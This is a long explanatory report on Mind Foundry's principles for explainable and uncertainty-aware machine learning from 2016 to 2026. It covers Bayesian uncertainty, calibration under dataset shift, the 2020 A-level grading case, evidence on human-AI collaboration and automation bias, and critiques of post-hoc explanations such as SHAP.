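# Mind Foundry's principles for responsible and explainable AI, 2016 to 2026

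## Oxford origins and models that report their uncertainty, 2016 to 2020

Mind Foundry is a British company that builds machine learning systems, software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Two University of Oxford professors, Stephen Roberts and Maike Osborne (named as Michael or Mike on older pages), founded it to commercialise their research. It has worked for insurers, infrastructure owners and government, and by 2026 it was presenting itself mainly as a defence supplier. For most of that time, its pitch has been that users should be able to see how a system reached a result and how far to trust it. The second part, having a model report how wrong it could be, comes from the founders' academic work.

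Oxford University Innovation, which commercialises the university's research, announced the company on 16 February 2016 in *Machine learning spinout from Oxford University unlocks big data insights*. Mind Foundry had raised £1.2 million in seed funding from private investors, the University of Oxford Isis Fund and the investment company Oxford Sciences Innovation. The technology came out of the Machine Learning Research Group in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. (A promotional article in Raconteur, a business publication, puts the company's birth in 2015.)

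Neither the 2016 announcement nor the text on Mind Foundry's June 2019 product launch mentions explanation or uncertainty. In the 2016 announcement, Roberts talked about turning a deluge of data into "actionable insight", and Osborne talked about real-time recommendations and high-frequency trading. The 2019 product was automated machine learning for business users without technical training.

### The basic terms

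An *interpretable model* is one whose workings a person can follow directly. The usual example is a small decision tree, which might refer a claim if it arrives within a month of the policy's start and has no police report, and otherwise pay it. A *black-box model* is one whose outputs nobody can understand by inspecting its learnt parameters. Most deep neural networks, which can have billions of numerical weights, are black boxes. The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) calls the effects of individual weights "non-interpretable". Developers who want reasons for a black box's output can add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model is built.

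*Uncertainty quantification* means attaching to each prediction a measure of how far off it could be. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from a Georgetown University research centre, describes it as training systems that "know what they don't know". *Calibration* is how well these measures match what happens. Of all the events to which a calibrated model gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Calibration is necessary but not enough to make a model useful. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a 5% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which claims to check.

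*AI assurance* means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted for its intended use. An assurer would want to test the system's stated uncertainty, among other things.

### Why a Bayesian model comes with an uncertainty

Bayesian inference represents anything unknown with a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which spreads probability over the possible answers before any data arrive, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. The posterior is a weighted range of answers whose width measures the uncertainty, so no separate step is needed to estimate it.

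*Gaussian Processes for Sequential Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Osborne and colleagues, 2012) uses a simple example to show why models should report their uncertainty. A standard least-squares fit to three data points, at x = 0, 1 and 2, gives one smooth curve that looks excellent. Many other curves fit the points almost equally well, but they differ widely between the points and beyond x = 2, where there are no data. Reporting only the first curve hides the fact that the forecast at x = 3 is close to a guess. Roberts, Osborne and colleagues write that to ignore uncertainty is to "risk false analysis, decision making and forecasting".

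Their remedy is the *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. The modeller picks a covariance function $k$, which fixes how strongly the values at two points go together (usually strongly for near neighbours and weakly for distant ones). For a new point $x_*$, given observations $y$ at points $x$ and ignoring measurement noise, the prediction has mean and variance

$$m_* = \mu(x_*) + k(x_*,x)\,K^{-1}(y-\mu(x))$$

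$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k(x_*,x)\,K^{-1}k(x,x_*)$$

where $\mu$ is the prior mean and $K$ holds the covariances among the observed points. The second line is the interesting one. Its first term is the uncertainty before any data, and its second term is what the observations take off. Far from the data $k(x_*,x)$ is close to zero, so nothing comes off and the model reports nearly its full prior uncertainty. That is the behaviour one would want from a system facing a case unlike any in its records.

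The system can also act on its uncertainty. Roberts and colleagues propose requesting a new observation whenever the uncertainty "has grown beyond acceptable limits", with the limits set by the cost of an observation. If a human expert's judgement takes the place of the observation, this is already a rule for when a machine should hand over to a person.

In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) extended the idea to deterministic calculations, such as integrals and the solution of differential equations. They argued that even these should return an uncertainty, because a computer that stops after finitely many steps has only partial information about the exact answer. In *Maike Osborne*, an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, Osborne traces a view of AI evaluation to this work: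 "a system should know, and say, how much it does not know".

The computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of data points it retains, so ten times the data takes roughly a thousand times the computation. Approximations help, but large neural networks are a harder case. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that Bayesian uncertainty estimates for deep learning often require significant computation and need better approximations. The Bayesian tradition gives a clear reason to require every model to report its uncertainty, but only some models can do so without heavy computation.

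### A fraud rate from ten claims

Suppose an insurer wants to know the fraud rate in two groups of claims. Investigators have checked 10 claims in the first group and found 2 frauds, and checked 1,000 in the second and found 200. The raw rate is 20% in both groups.

Start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ frauds in $n$ claims the posterior is a Beta distribution with

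$$\text{mean } m = \frac{s+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}$$

For the first group this gives an estimated rate of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.12. For the second it gives 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.013. The first estimate is above 20% because the uniform prior has a mean of 0.5, which shifts the estimate from a small sample towards that value. With 1,000 claims the effect is negligible. There is a 95% probability that the first group's rate lies between about 0.06 and 0.52, and the second's between about 0.18 and 0.23.

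Suppose the insurer launches a full investigation of any group whose fraud rate is above 30%. The probability of exceeding that threshold is about 31% for the first group and practically zero for the second, so software can safely decide not to investigate the second. A system that passed on only the point estimates would rank the first group as the worse risk because of two fraudulent claims. If the system also passes on the standard deviations, the insurer can refer any group with a standard deviation above, say, 0.05 to a human investigator. This rule refers the first group and leaves the second to run automatically. The investigator can then check more claims from the first group, which will shrink its standard deviation.

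This rule does not determine whether an individual claim is fraudulent. Even if the insurer knew that the second group's rate was exactly 0.20, the next claim would still have a one in five chance of being fraudulent. More data from the same group reduces uncertainty about the rate, but does not remove that chance. A referral rule has to specify whether it uses the uncertainty about the rate or the uncertainty that would remain if the rate were known.

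### "Humble and honest" algorithms

Davide Zilli turned this into a public message. According to Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* page, Zilli had worked in the Oxford group on detecting malarial mosquitoes by sound, and joined the company as a research scientist when it left the university. On 2 March 2020 the derivatives-industry site FOW ran an article in which Zilli (2020), by then client services director, called for "humble and honest" algorithms with transparency "baked in".

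The article opens with two controversies, the Apple Card and Amazon's recruitment tool, without giving details of either. The evidence of bias is stronger in the Amazon case. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for scoring job applicants after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learnt from a decade of applications that came mostly from men. In November 2019, complaints that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands went viral. VentureBeat's *Algorithms are like convex mirrors that refract human biases* reported at the time that Apple and its banking partner Goldman Sachs were investigating, and that their representatives could not explain what had happened. In a companion piece for investors, AlphaWeek's *Trusting the Tech*, Zilli stated as fact that the algorithms in both cases had introduced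 gender bias. That claim did not hold up for the Apple Card. New York's financial regulator reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised customer service and transparency. The Apple Card case therefore supports Zilli's argument for explanation better than the argument about bias.

Most of Zilli's proposals concern the process around a model. The software should warn users of possible bias while they prepare data, and it should keep an audit trail of each step so that others can repeat the work. Users should be able to compare models and choose one themselves, whereas fully automated tools choose for them. Zilli's example of a hard choice is whether to use gender, which may be useful for predicting disease risk but unacceptable in many other settings.

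Uncertainty comes up twice. After deployment, a platform should "evaluate model certainty" and raise an alert when a model needs retraining. Zilli also wrote that deep neural networks are "inherently less transparent than probabilistic methods", which operate in a more "honest" way. This second point conflates transparency with reporting uncertainty, which the definitions above treat as separate properties. A decision tree can be easy to follow without giving any measure of uncertainty. Gaussian processes always give one, but few claims handlers would call them transparent, because each prediction is a weighted combination of every case in the data.

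A model can also report its uncertainty accurately and still be unfair. A hiring model, for example, could predict a biased employer's past decisions with perfectly calibrated probabilities. Zilli's goal that humble algorithms deliver "unbiased, categorical predictions" also contains some tension, because an uncertain model should often withhold a categorical prediction. The article gives no test or measured result that addresses these concerns. It also describes Mind Foundry as a pioneer of such algorithms "from the very beginning", which fits the founders' papers much better than it fits the company's own announcements of 2016 and 2019.

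Researchers later defined "humble" AI more fully. In *Humble AI in the real world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) studied a hiring platform, applying a 2023 definition of humble AI that includes scepticism about what statistical learning can do. One of their concerns was that applicants with non-traditional backgrounds are less likely to rank highly, a problem that can be hard to assess with standard fairness checks.

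By 2026 Mind Foundry had made the demand part of the first of its three stated principles. In that principle, on its home page, *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, the company promises models that "assess and relay their certainty".

### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

A model computes its uncertainty from its assumptions, so bad assumptions produce unreliable uncertainty estimates. In the fraud example, the uniform prior could be replaced with one that reflects an insurer's belief that about 2% of claims are fraudulent, held as firmly as if it rested on 100 earlier claims. The same 2 frauds in 10 claims would then give an estimate of 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.018. The first group would fall below the referral threshold of 0.05, so no human would see it. That would be fine if the insurer's belief were right, but if the group contained an organised fraud ring,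 the system would be confident because of a mistaken prior rather than the ten claims.

Hennig and colleagues found the same thing in a cleaner setting. They estimated integrals with two Gaussian process priors, one that assumed a very smooth function and one that allowed a rough one. On a smooth function, the smooth prior converged fast and its error estimates tracked the real errors reasonably well, while the rough prior's estimates shrank more slowly than its real errors did. On a function drawn from the rough prior, the smooth prior was "strongly over-confident". (In the variance formula above, the observed values $y$ do not appear at all. Once the modeller has fixed the covariance function, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the data lie, and surprising values do nothing to widen it.)

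The other common failure comes when the data change after training. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers), eight of them pretrained on Earth-observation imagery. They then degraded the test images from four classification datasets with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity. The training and calibration images stayed clean, as they would for a developer who cannot collect images of future bad weather in advance.

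Their main measure was expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of predictions it holds. A model that is 90% confident on a batch of images and gets 60% of them right has an error of 0.3 on that batch.

On clean images, mean accuracy was 0.84 and calibration error averaged under 0.04. At the third grade of cloud, accuracy fell to 0.34 and calibration error exceeded 0.2 for 15 of the 16 encoders. At the fifth, with cloud over the whole image, accuracy was 0.15 and calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. A classifier is expected to fail when cloud covers the field, but confidence did not fall to match. Choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clean images would not have helped much, because the ranking on those images had almost no relation to the ranking under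 cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07 at the third grade).

Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (dividing the model's scores by one constant, fitted on clean data) | Almost no change at the third grade of cloud: error went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the Earth-observation encoders |
| Averaging five separately trained classifiers | Partial help at the third grade; for one encoder it made things worse at the fifth |
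| A Gaussian process in place of the usual classifier | Error roughly halved under severe cloud, but tripled on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108 |

The method in the last row is closest to the founders' own. It offers a real gain but has a significant drawback, and an operator who mostly sees clear skies might reasonably decide against it.

They also tested the hand-over rule by setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, as if for a human to check. On clean images, this raised the accuracy of the remaining predictions. The benefit shrank as the corruption worsened and eventually disappeared, because the model made many of its errors with high confidence and so they were not set aside. An insurer that used a model's stated confidence to decide which claims to refer would face the same risk if fraudsters changed their methods, though the size of the effect on claims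 data is unknown. The corruptions were synthetic, and the encoders stayed frozen; full retraining might give different results.

Work on real shifts is somewhat more encouraging. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, with changes such as new hospital scanners and new geographical locations. Averaging several models and starting from a large pretrained model both improved calibration under shift. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration data also helped. But improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, much as with the Gaussian process above. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also reports that recalibrating models after training can make their calibration worse under severe shift.

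Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a referral rule might work better if it were based on the network's internal representation of each input instead of the model's confidence, for instance by measuring that representation's distance from the nearest training examples. They leave open whether this would improve calibration.

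## The three pillars and the role of human decision-makers, 2021

In February 2021 four Mind Foundry staff held a roundtable on ethics in government AI as part of CivTech5 Demo Week. The company was working with the Scottish Government through CivTech, a programme that invites businesses to solve public-sector problems. *AI In Government*, Mind Foundry's recap of the discussion, sets out three principles that Brian Mullins, then chief executive, called the company's pillars.

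*First Principles Transparency* means that developers must think about transparency before they choose a technology or design an architecture. Such considerations "can't be made after the fact", Mullins said. (The 2021 wording does not include the later promise that models will relay their certainty.)

*Human-AI Collaboration* covers intuitive design and techniques for coordinating people and software. Mullins named active learning, in which the system chooses the cases an expert should label next, and human-agent collectives, which are teams of people and software agents.

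*Continuous Metalearning* is a set of technologies that "learn and learn about the learning process", so that models adapt as the world and the data change. Mullins also presented it as a safeguard against unintended consequences.

Mullins conceded that working this way is harder than moving quickly, but argued that it costs less over a system's lifetime. The recap gives no figures for this.

### Complex models and the "ethical hammer"

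Davide Zilli, by then vice president of applied machine learning, did not read the first pillar as ruling out black-box models. Complex modelling is "not inherently bad", Zilli said, and most recent advances had depended on it. People need to understand how a system is constructed so that they can judge its performance. On this reading, the pillar is rather hard to fail, since a developer could think carefully about transparency at the outset and still choose a black box.

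Alistair Garfoot, director of intelligence architecture, added that humans are uninterpretable too, and can lie, yet we trust them with decisions. Later in the discussion, Mullins said that society has checks for human bias and is used to applying them, whereas AI models had no equivalent and could repeat one mistake at scale.

Mullins also said that there is no ethical algorithm, any more than there is an "ethical hammer", and that one has to look at the entire system, including what people do with its output. A thought experiment showed why accuracy alone is not enough. A language model has to sort the people in witness statements into good and bad, and is told that Sherlock Holmes has entered a stage. Nothing in that sentence shows whether Holmes is good or bad, but a model trained on Conan Doyle's books would draw on his reputation. Even a correct answer would be correct for the wrong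 reasons, and a test that only counted correct answers would not detect the problem.

Alessandra Tosi, a senior machine learning scientist, described three roles for people: designing AI systems, acting on their outputs and living with the effects. A prediction usually affects society only when somebody acts on it, so that person has to interpret it and allow for its uncertainty. Tosi argued for keeping people in that role because most available systems were "not mature enough" to act independently. That argument weakens as systems improve, whereas one based on accountability or the rights of the people affected would not.

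### The A-level grades of 2020

The main example at the roundtable was the grading of A-levels, the exams on which English universities base most of their offers to school leavers. The government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then asked teachers to give the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and to rank the students within each grade.

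A statistical model predicted the spread of grades for each subject at each school. It used the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The exam boards then gave out the predicted grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the students.

In an invented history class of 20, the teachers propose 5 As, 9 Bs and 6 Cs, but the model predicts 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. The students ranked third to fifth drop from A to B, the ninth to fourteenth from B to C, and the last four from C to D. In total, 13 of the 20 students drop one grade. A student can get a higher grade only by moving up the ranking, because the number of As is fixed.

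*Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a study for Ofqual by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, compared teachers' grades with the model's for 457,420 A-level entries. The model lowered 39% of them, raised just over 2% and left 59% unchanged. For 10.3% of candidates, the reductions added up to three grades or more across their subjects. Groups of fewer than five students kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were too weak to adjust them, and groups of five to 15 got a blend of the two. Ofqual had also decided that the model would not reflect trends in a school's improvement, because it thought doing so risked unfairness. Students received the calculated grades on 13 August. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual gave each student the higher of the two grades.

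Mullins blamed the choice of method and the use of data that did not represent what the model was meant to predict. In the history class, for example, the model based its prediction of a student's grade largely on data from other students. In the company's alternative, the teacher would make the decision. The model would supply predictions, and the teacher would put them in context and look for an intervention that could help the student.

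That would be a sensible tool in January, when there is still time to help, but in August Ofqual had to make a grade from one school mean the same as a grade from another. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains why it did not just accept the teachers' grades. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and some schools were more optimistic than others. Giving teachers better predictions would not remove their incentive to grade generously when other schools might do the same.

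The reversal was a rough test of letting teachers decide, though without a model to help them. According to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than those of earlier years, but most relationships between grades and the other features studied had not changed substantially. Noden and colleagues point out that nobody can know which grade was right for any one student. After allowing for school and subject, they found no evidence that poorer students were more likely to have a three-grade gap.

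The case fits the first pillar less well than the company suggested. Ofqual published the formula for its model, which it had chosen partly because it was easy to explain to schools. People objected in large part because they could see how the system worked. The example better supports Mullins's remark about judging the entire system.

### Statistical bias and fairness

Tosi wanted a definition of bias that developers could measure. The recap prints it as "the difference between the expected value of an estimator and its estimate", which is wrong. For an estimator $\hat\theta$ of a true value $\theta$, the bias is

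$$\text{Bias}(\hat\theta) = E[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

The comparison is with the true value. An estimate is the result from one sample. The difference between it and the expected value is sampling error, which averages to zero for any estimator, even a bad one.

The fraud-rate formula from the uniform prior, $(s+1)/(n+2)$, shows the difference. If the true rate is 0.20 and investigators check 10 claims, the expected estimate is $(2+1)/12 = 0.25$, so the bias is 0.05. The printed definition gives −0.08 if they find three frauds, for an estimate of 0.33, and +0.08 if they find one, so a developer who used it would be measuring chance variation in the sample.

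Low bias does not make a system fair, even when bias is correctly defined. A model that overestimates one group's risk by ten points and underestimates an equally large group's risk by ten has no bias overall. The choice of what to predict can also be unfair. Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care using past spending as a stand-in for illness. The algorithm was accurate about spending, but it selected too few Black patients because less money is spent on them than on others who are equally ill. In the auditors' simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

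### Which claims an expert should review

Active learning is the most concrete technique that Mullins named under Human-AI Collaboration. It runs in a loop:

1. Experts label a first batch of claims as fraudulent or genuine, and the model trains on them.
2. The model scores the claims that nobody has labelled.
3. A selection rule picks a few of these for an expert.
4. The expert labels them, the developers retrain the model with the new labels, and the loop returns to the second step.

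Suppose the model gives three claims fraud scores of 0.51, 0.97 and 0.03. A common rule picks the claim with the highest entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This comes to 1.00 bit for the first claim and 0.19 for each of the others. The expert's label on the first claim will settle a case that the model could not, and retraining can extend the answer to similar claims. The model already rates the second claim as very likely to be fraud, so a label that confirms this adds very little information.

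The expert might still review the second claim, as an audit. Mind Foundry's *What is Continuously Learning AI?* recommends both kinds of review, and notes that when experts disagree with high-certainty predictions, the model may be unreliable. If the model is well calibrated, about three of every 100 claims with scores near 0.97 should turn out to be genuine. If an expert reads 100 and finds that 20 are genuine, something is wrong with the model.

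The third claim is as certain as the second and deserves an audit for the same reason. It may be the easiest to neglect, because an insurer would normally pay it without further review. Auditing such claims can catch confident errors that a referral rule misses, such as failing to recognise a new kind of fraud.

The model will learn little from the label on the first claim if similar claims really are fraudulent about half the time. Mind Foundry suggests using the expert's opinion because fraud cases can take years to conclude. This is practical, but the audit then measures agreement with the expert, who may also be wrong. That agreement is even less informative if the expert saw the model's score before judging the claim.

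### Whether people and AI do better together

Garfoot expected collaboration between people and AI to produce the most value over the next few years, with AI helping where people are prone to mistakes. The broadest test of this idea is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

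| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people decide between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks where people create content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The same, where humans alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 |

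AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results from people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

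This complicates Garfoot's argument. AI can help people most on tasks where they make many mistakes, but on those same tasks, giving a human the final say tends to produce worse results than the AI could achieve alone. The finding covers only the performance measured in the experiments, and there can be legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge anyway. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, which matters to Mind Foundry because it sells both.

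Newer evidence is broadly consistent with these findings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of humans alone or AI alone by 0.35 in the 171 effects that allowed the comparison. This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over humans alone, and those that divided the work into separate sub-tasks did better on both measures. These patterns are exploratory and do not establish causes. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it is less relevant to a fraud score than the 2024 study is.

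Medical trials give some idea of how people and AI can work together well. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a trial of difficult written cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez tentatively suggests that the results differ because a radiologist can easily check a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. If that is right, a fraud tool that points to a mismatched invoice should help a claims handler more than one that only displays a score of 0.97.

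### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In one experiment that Sánchez discusses, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the results show that experts are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it affects them in practice.

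In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved performance overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger.

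The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Workplaces can create the same obstacle. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool listed in a Dutch public register of algorithms. The register emphasises that caseworkers have the final say. A participant in the study pointed out that the register cannot show caseworkers' working conditions, which might include time pressure and having to justify in writing any departure from the tool's recommendation.

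People who overrule an algorithm often make worse decisions than it would have. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness.

Human review does not reliably remove bias either. Mind Foundry's *Artificial Intelligence*, a later article for the public sector, describes human-AI collaboration as "working to eliminate inherent biases". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own biases still had an influence.

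### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require human discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. Green first objects that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors. Explanations can make oversight worse by increasing trust in incorrect recommendations.

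The second objection is that the promise of oversight makes bad algorithms easier to adopt and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, both the technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green argues that if officials distrust an algorithm so much that they want people to override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it. This objection applies directly to Tosi's argument from immaturity, because immature systems are the ones that most need competent overseers.

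Green does not want to remove people from these decisions. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Green would rely mostly on the algorithm where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. Green also sees promise in having people make a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's output.

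Mind Foundry can answer part of Green's criticism, which concerns human judgement at the moment of each decision. In an audit through active learning, an expert instead labels a sample of claims without seeing their scores, which can expose a pattern of errors that no handler would notice one claim at a time. Mullins's insistence on judging the entire system is also close to Green's own view. But the roundtable included no experiment showing that people made better decisions with the company's tools. For a fraud product, the experiment would have to compare claims handlers alone, the model alone and the two together on claims whose outcomes the insurer already knows.

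## Explaining models and monitoring them after deployment, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Mind Foundry worked with Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher and data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, on a research paper about machine learning governance, meaning the checks, records and responsibilities that surround a model. A four-part blog series summarising the paper began on 18 May 2023 with Mind Foundry's *What makes a machine learning model trustworthy?* (2023). It focuses on fairness, interpretability and *drift*, a mismatch between the data a model learnt from and the data it processes in use.

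Mittelstadt had publicly questioned company principles in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). The paper counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles for AI, many of them close to those of medical ethics. Unlike AI developers, however, doctors share a duty to the patient, have a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into routine practice, and can lose their licences. A review cited in the paper found that a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it. Mittelstadt warned that principles may offer only "false assurances" without outside bodies to step in when self-regulation fails.

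Mind Foundry's three pillars are principles of this kind. The company has built techniques and products around them, which partly supply the missing methods. It can't provide outside accountability itself. Mittelstadt proposed independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems for that purpose.

### Interpretable models or explained black boxes

The company has said which models it prefers. When the Ethical AI Governance Group put it on a map of ethical AI start-ups, Mind Foundry wrote in its announcement that it favours "interpretable and explainable AI models" over black boxes, and that neural networks are not always appropriate in high-stakes applications. (The group had vetted nearly 150 companies and listed Mind Foundry under targeted AI solutions and under model monitoring. The announcement gives no vetting criteria, so the listing is weak evidence of quality.)

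Mind Foundry's *How Complex Models Can Be Made Explainable for Insurance*, a May 2024 article for insurers, is more accepting of black boxes. It still recommends natively explainable models "wherever possible", but allows black boxes with post-hoc explanations where a task is too complex for simpler models. This position is consistent with Zilli's view in 2021 that complexity is not inherently bad. The article's main example is the gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The article doesn't specify how much extra accuracy would justify a black box, or give any figures for what insurers gain from one.

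One of the post-hoc methods it recommends is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a pricing model charges a baseline customer £400. Giving that customer Anna's mileage raises the premium to £460, giving them Anna's vehicle type instead raises it to £440, and giving them both raises it to £540, which is what Anna pays. The amount that each input adds depends on which one changes first:

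| Order | Mileage adds | Vehicle type adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage first | £60 | £80 |
| Vehicle type first | £100 | £40 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | £80 | £60 |

For $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of inputs that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ take Anna's values. (SHAP usually averages over many possible values of the other inputs, where this example uses a single baseline.) The two values add up to £140, exactly the gap between Anna's premium and the baseline.

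But cutting her mileage to the baseline would reduce Anna's premium from £540 to £440, saving her £100. The Shapley value is lower because mileage and vehicle type together add £40 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the rule splits that £40 equally between them. Under a second model, the premium might be £480 with her mileage alone, £460 with her vehicle alone and £540 with both. The Shapley values would be the same, but Anna would save only £80. She couldn't tell from those values which model had set her premium. Mind Foundry suggests that insurers could turn Shapley values into natural-language explanations of why a premium has risen. Under the first model, a letter telling Anna that her mileage added £80 would match the Shapley value but mislead her about how much she could save.

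### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterward. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. Even an explanation that predicts the black box's outputs well may rely on different inputs. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that the tool may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

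Rudin also calls it a myth that a model must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. On structured data with meaningful columns, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve performance significantly. Insurance records are also usually structured, with meaningful columns such as mileage and claims history.

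Anna's £80 follows correctly from the definition, but it reveals little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. The paper proves that SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, though it is for shallow ones. A company that offers SHAP explanations would therefore have to disclose something more, such as a limit on the model's complexity.

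The best reply concerns how people use explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either, yet we rely on them. In one experiment it cites, post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. In another, teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the software highlighted the relevant parts of the image. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations increased automation bias or made teams perform worse. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin directly, arguing that explanations of single predictions can complement an overall understanding of a model if researchers validate them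 systematically.

These findings are compatible with the proofs, because Günther and colleagues show what follows from an explanation when nothing else is known about the model, and a real pricing model may behave much more simply than the worst case. Someone has to check that it does, though, and the checks have problems too. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild models' predictions from explanations alone. SHAP did best on real datasets with related inputs, but was slightly worse than a simpler method where the inputs were independent. Some established measures of explanation quality gave better scores to explanations that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

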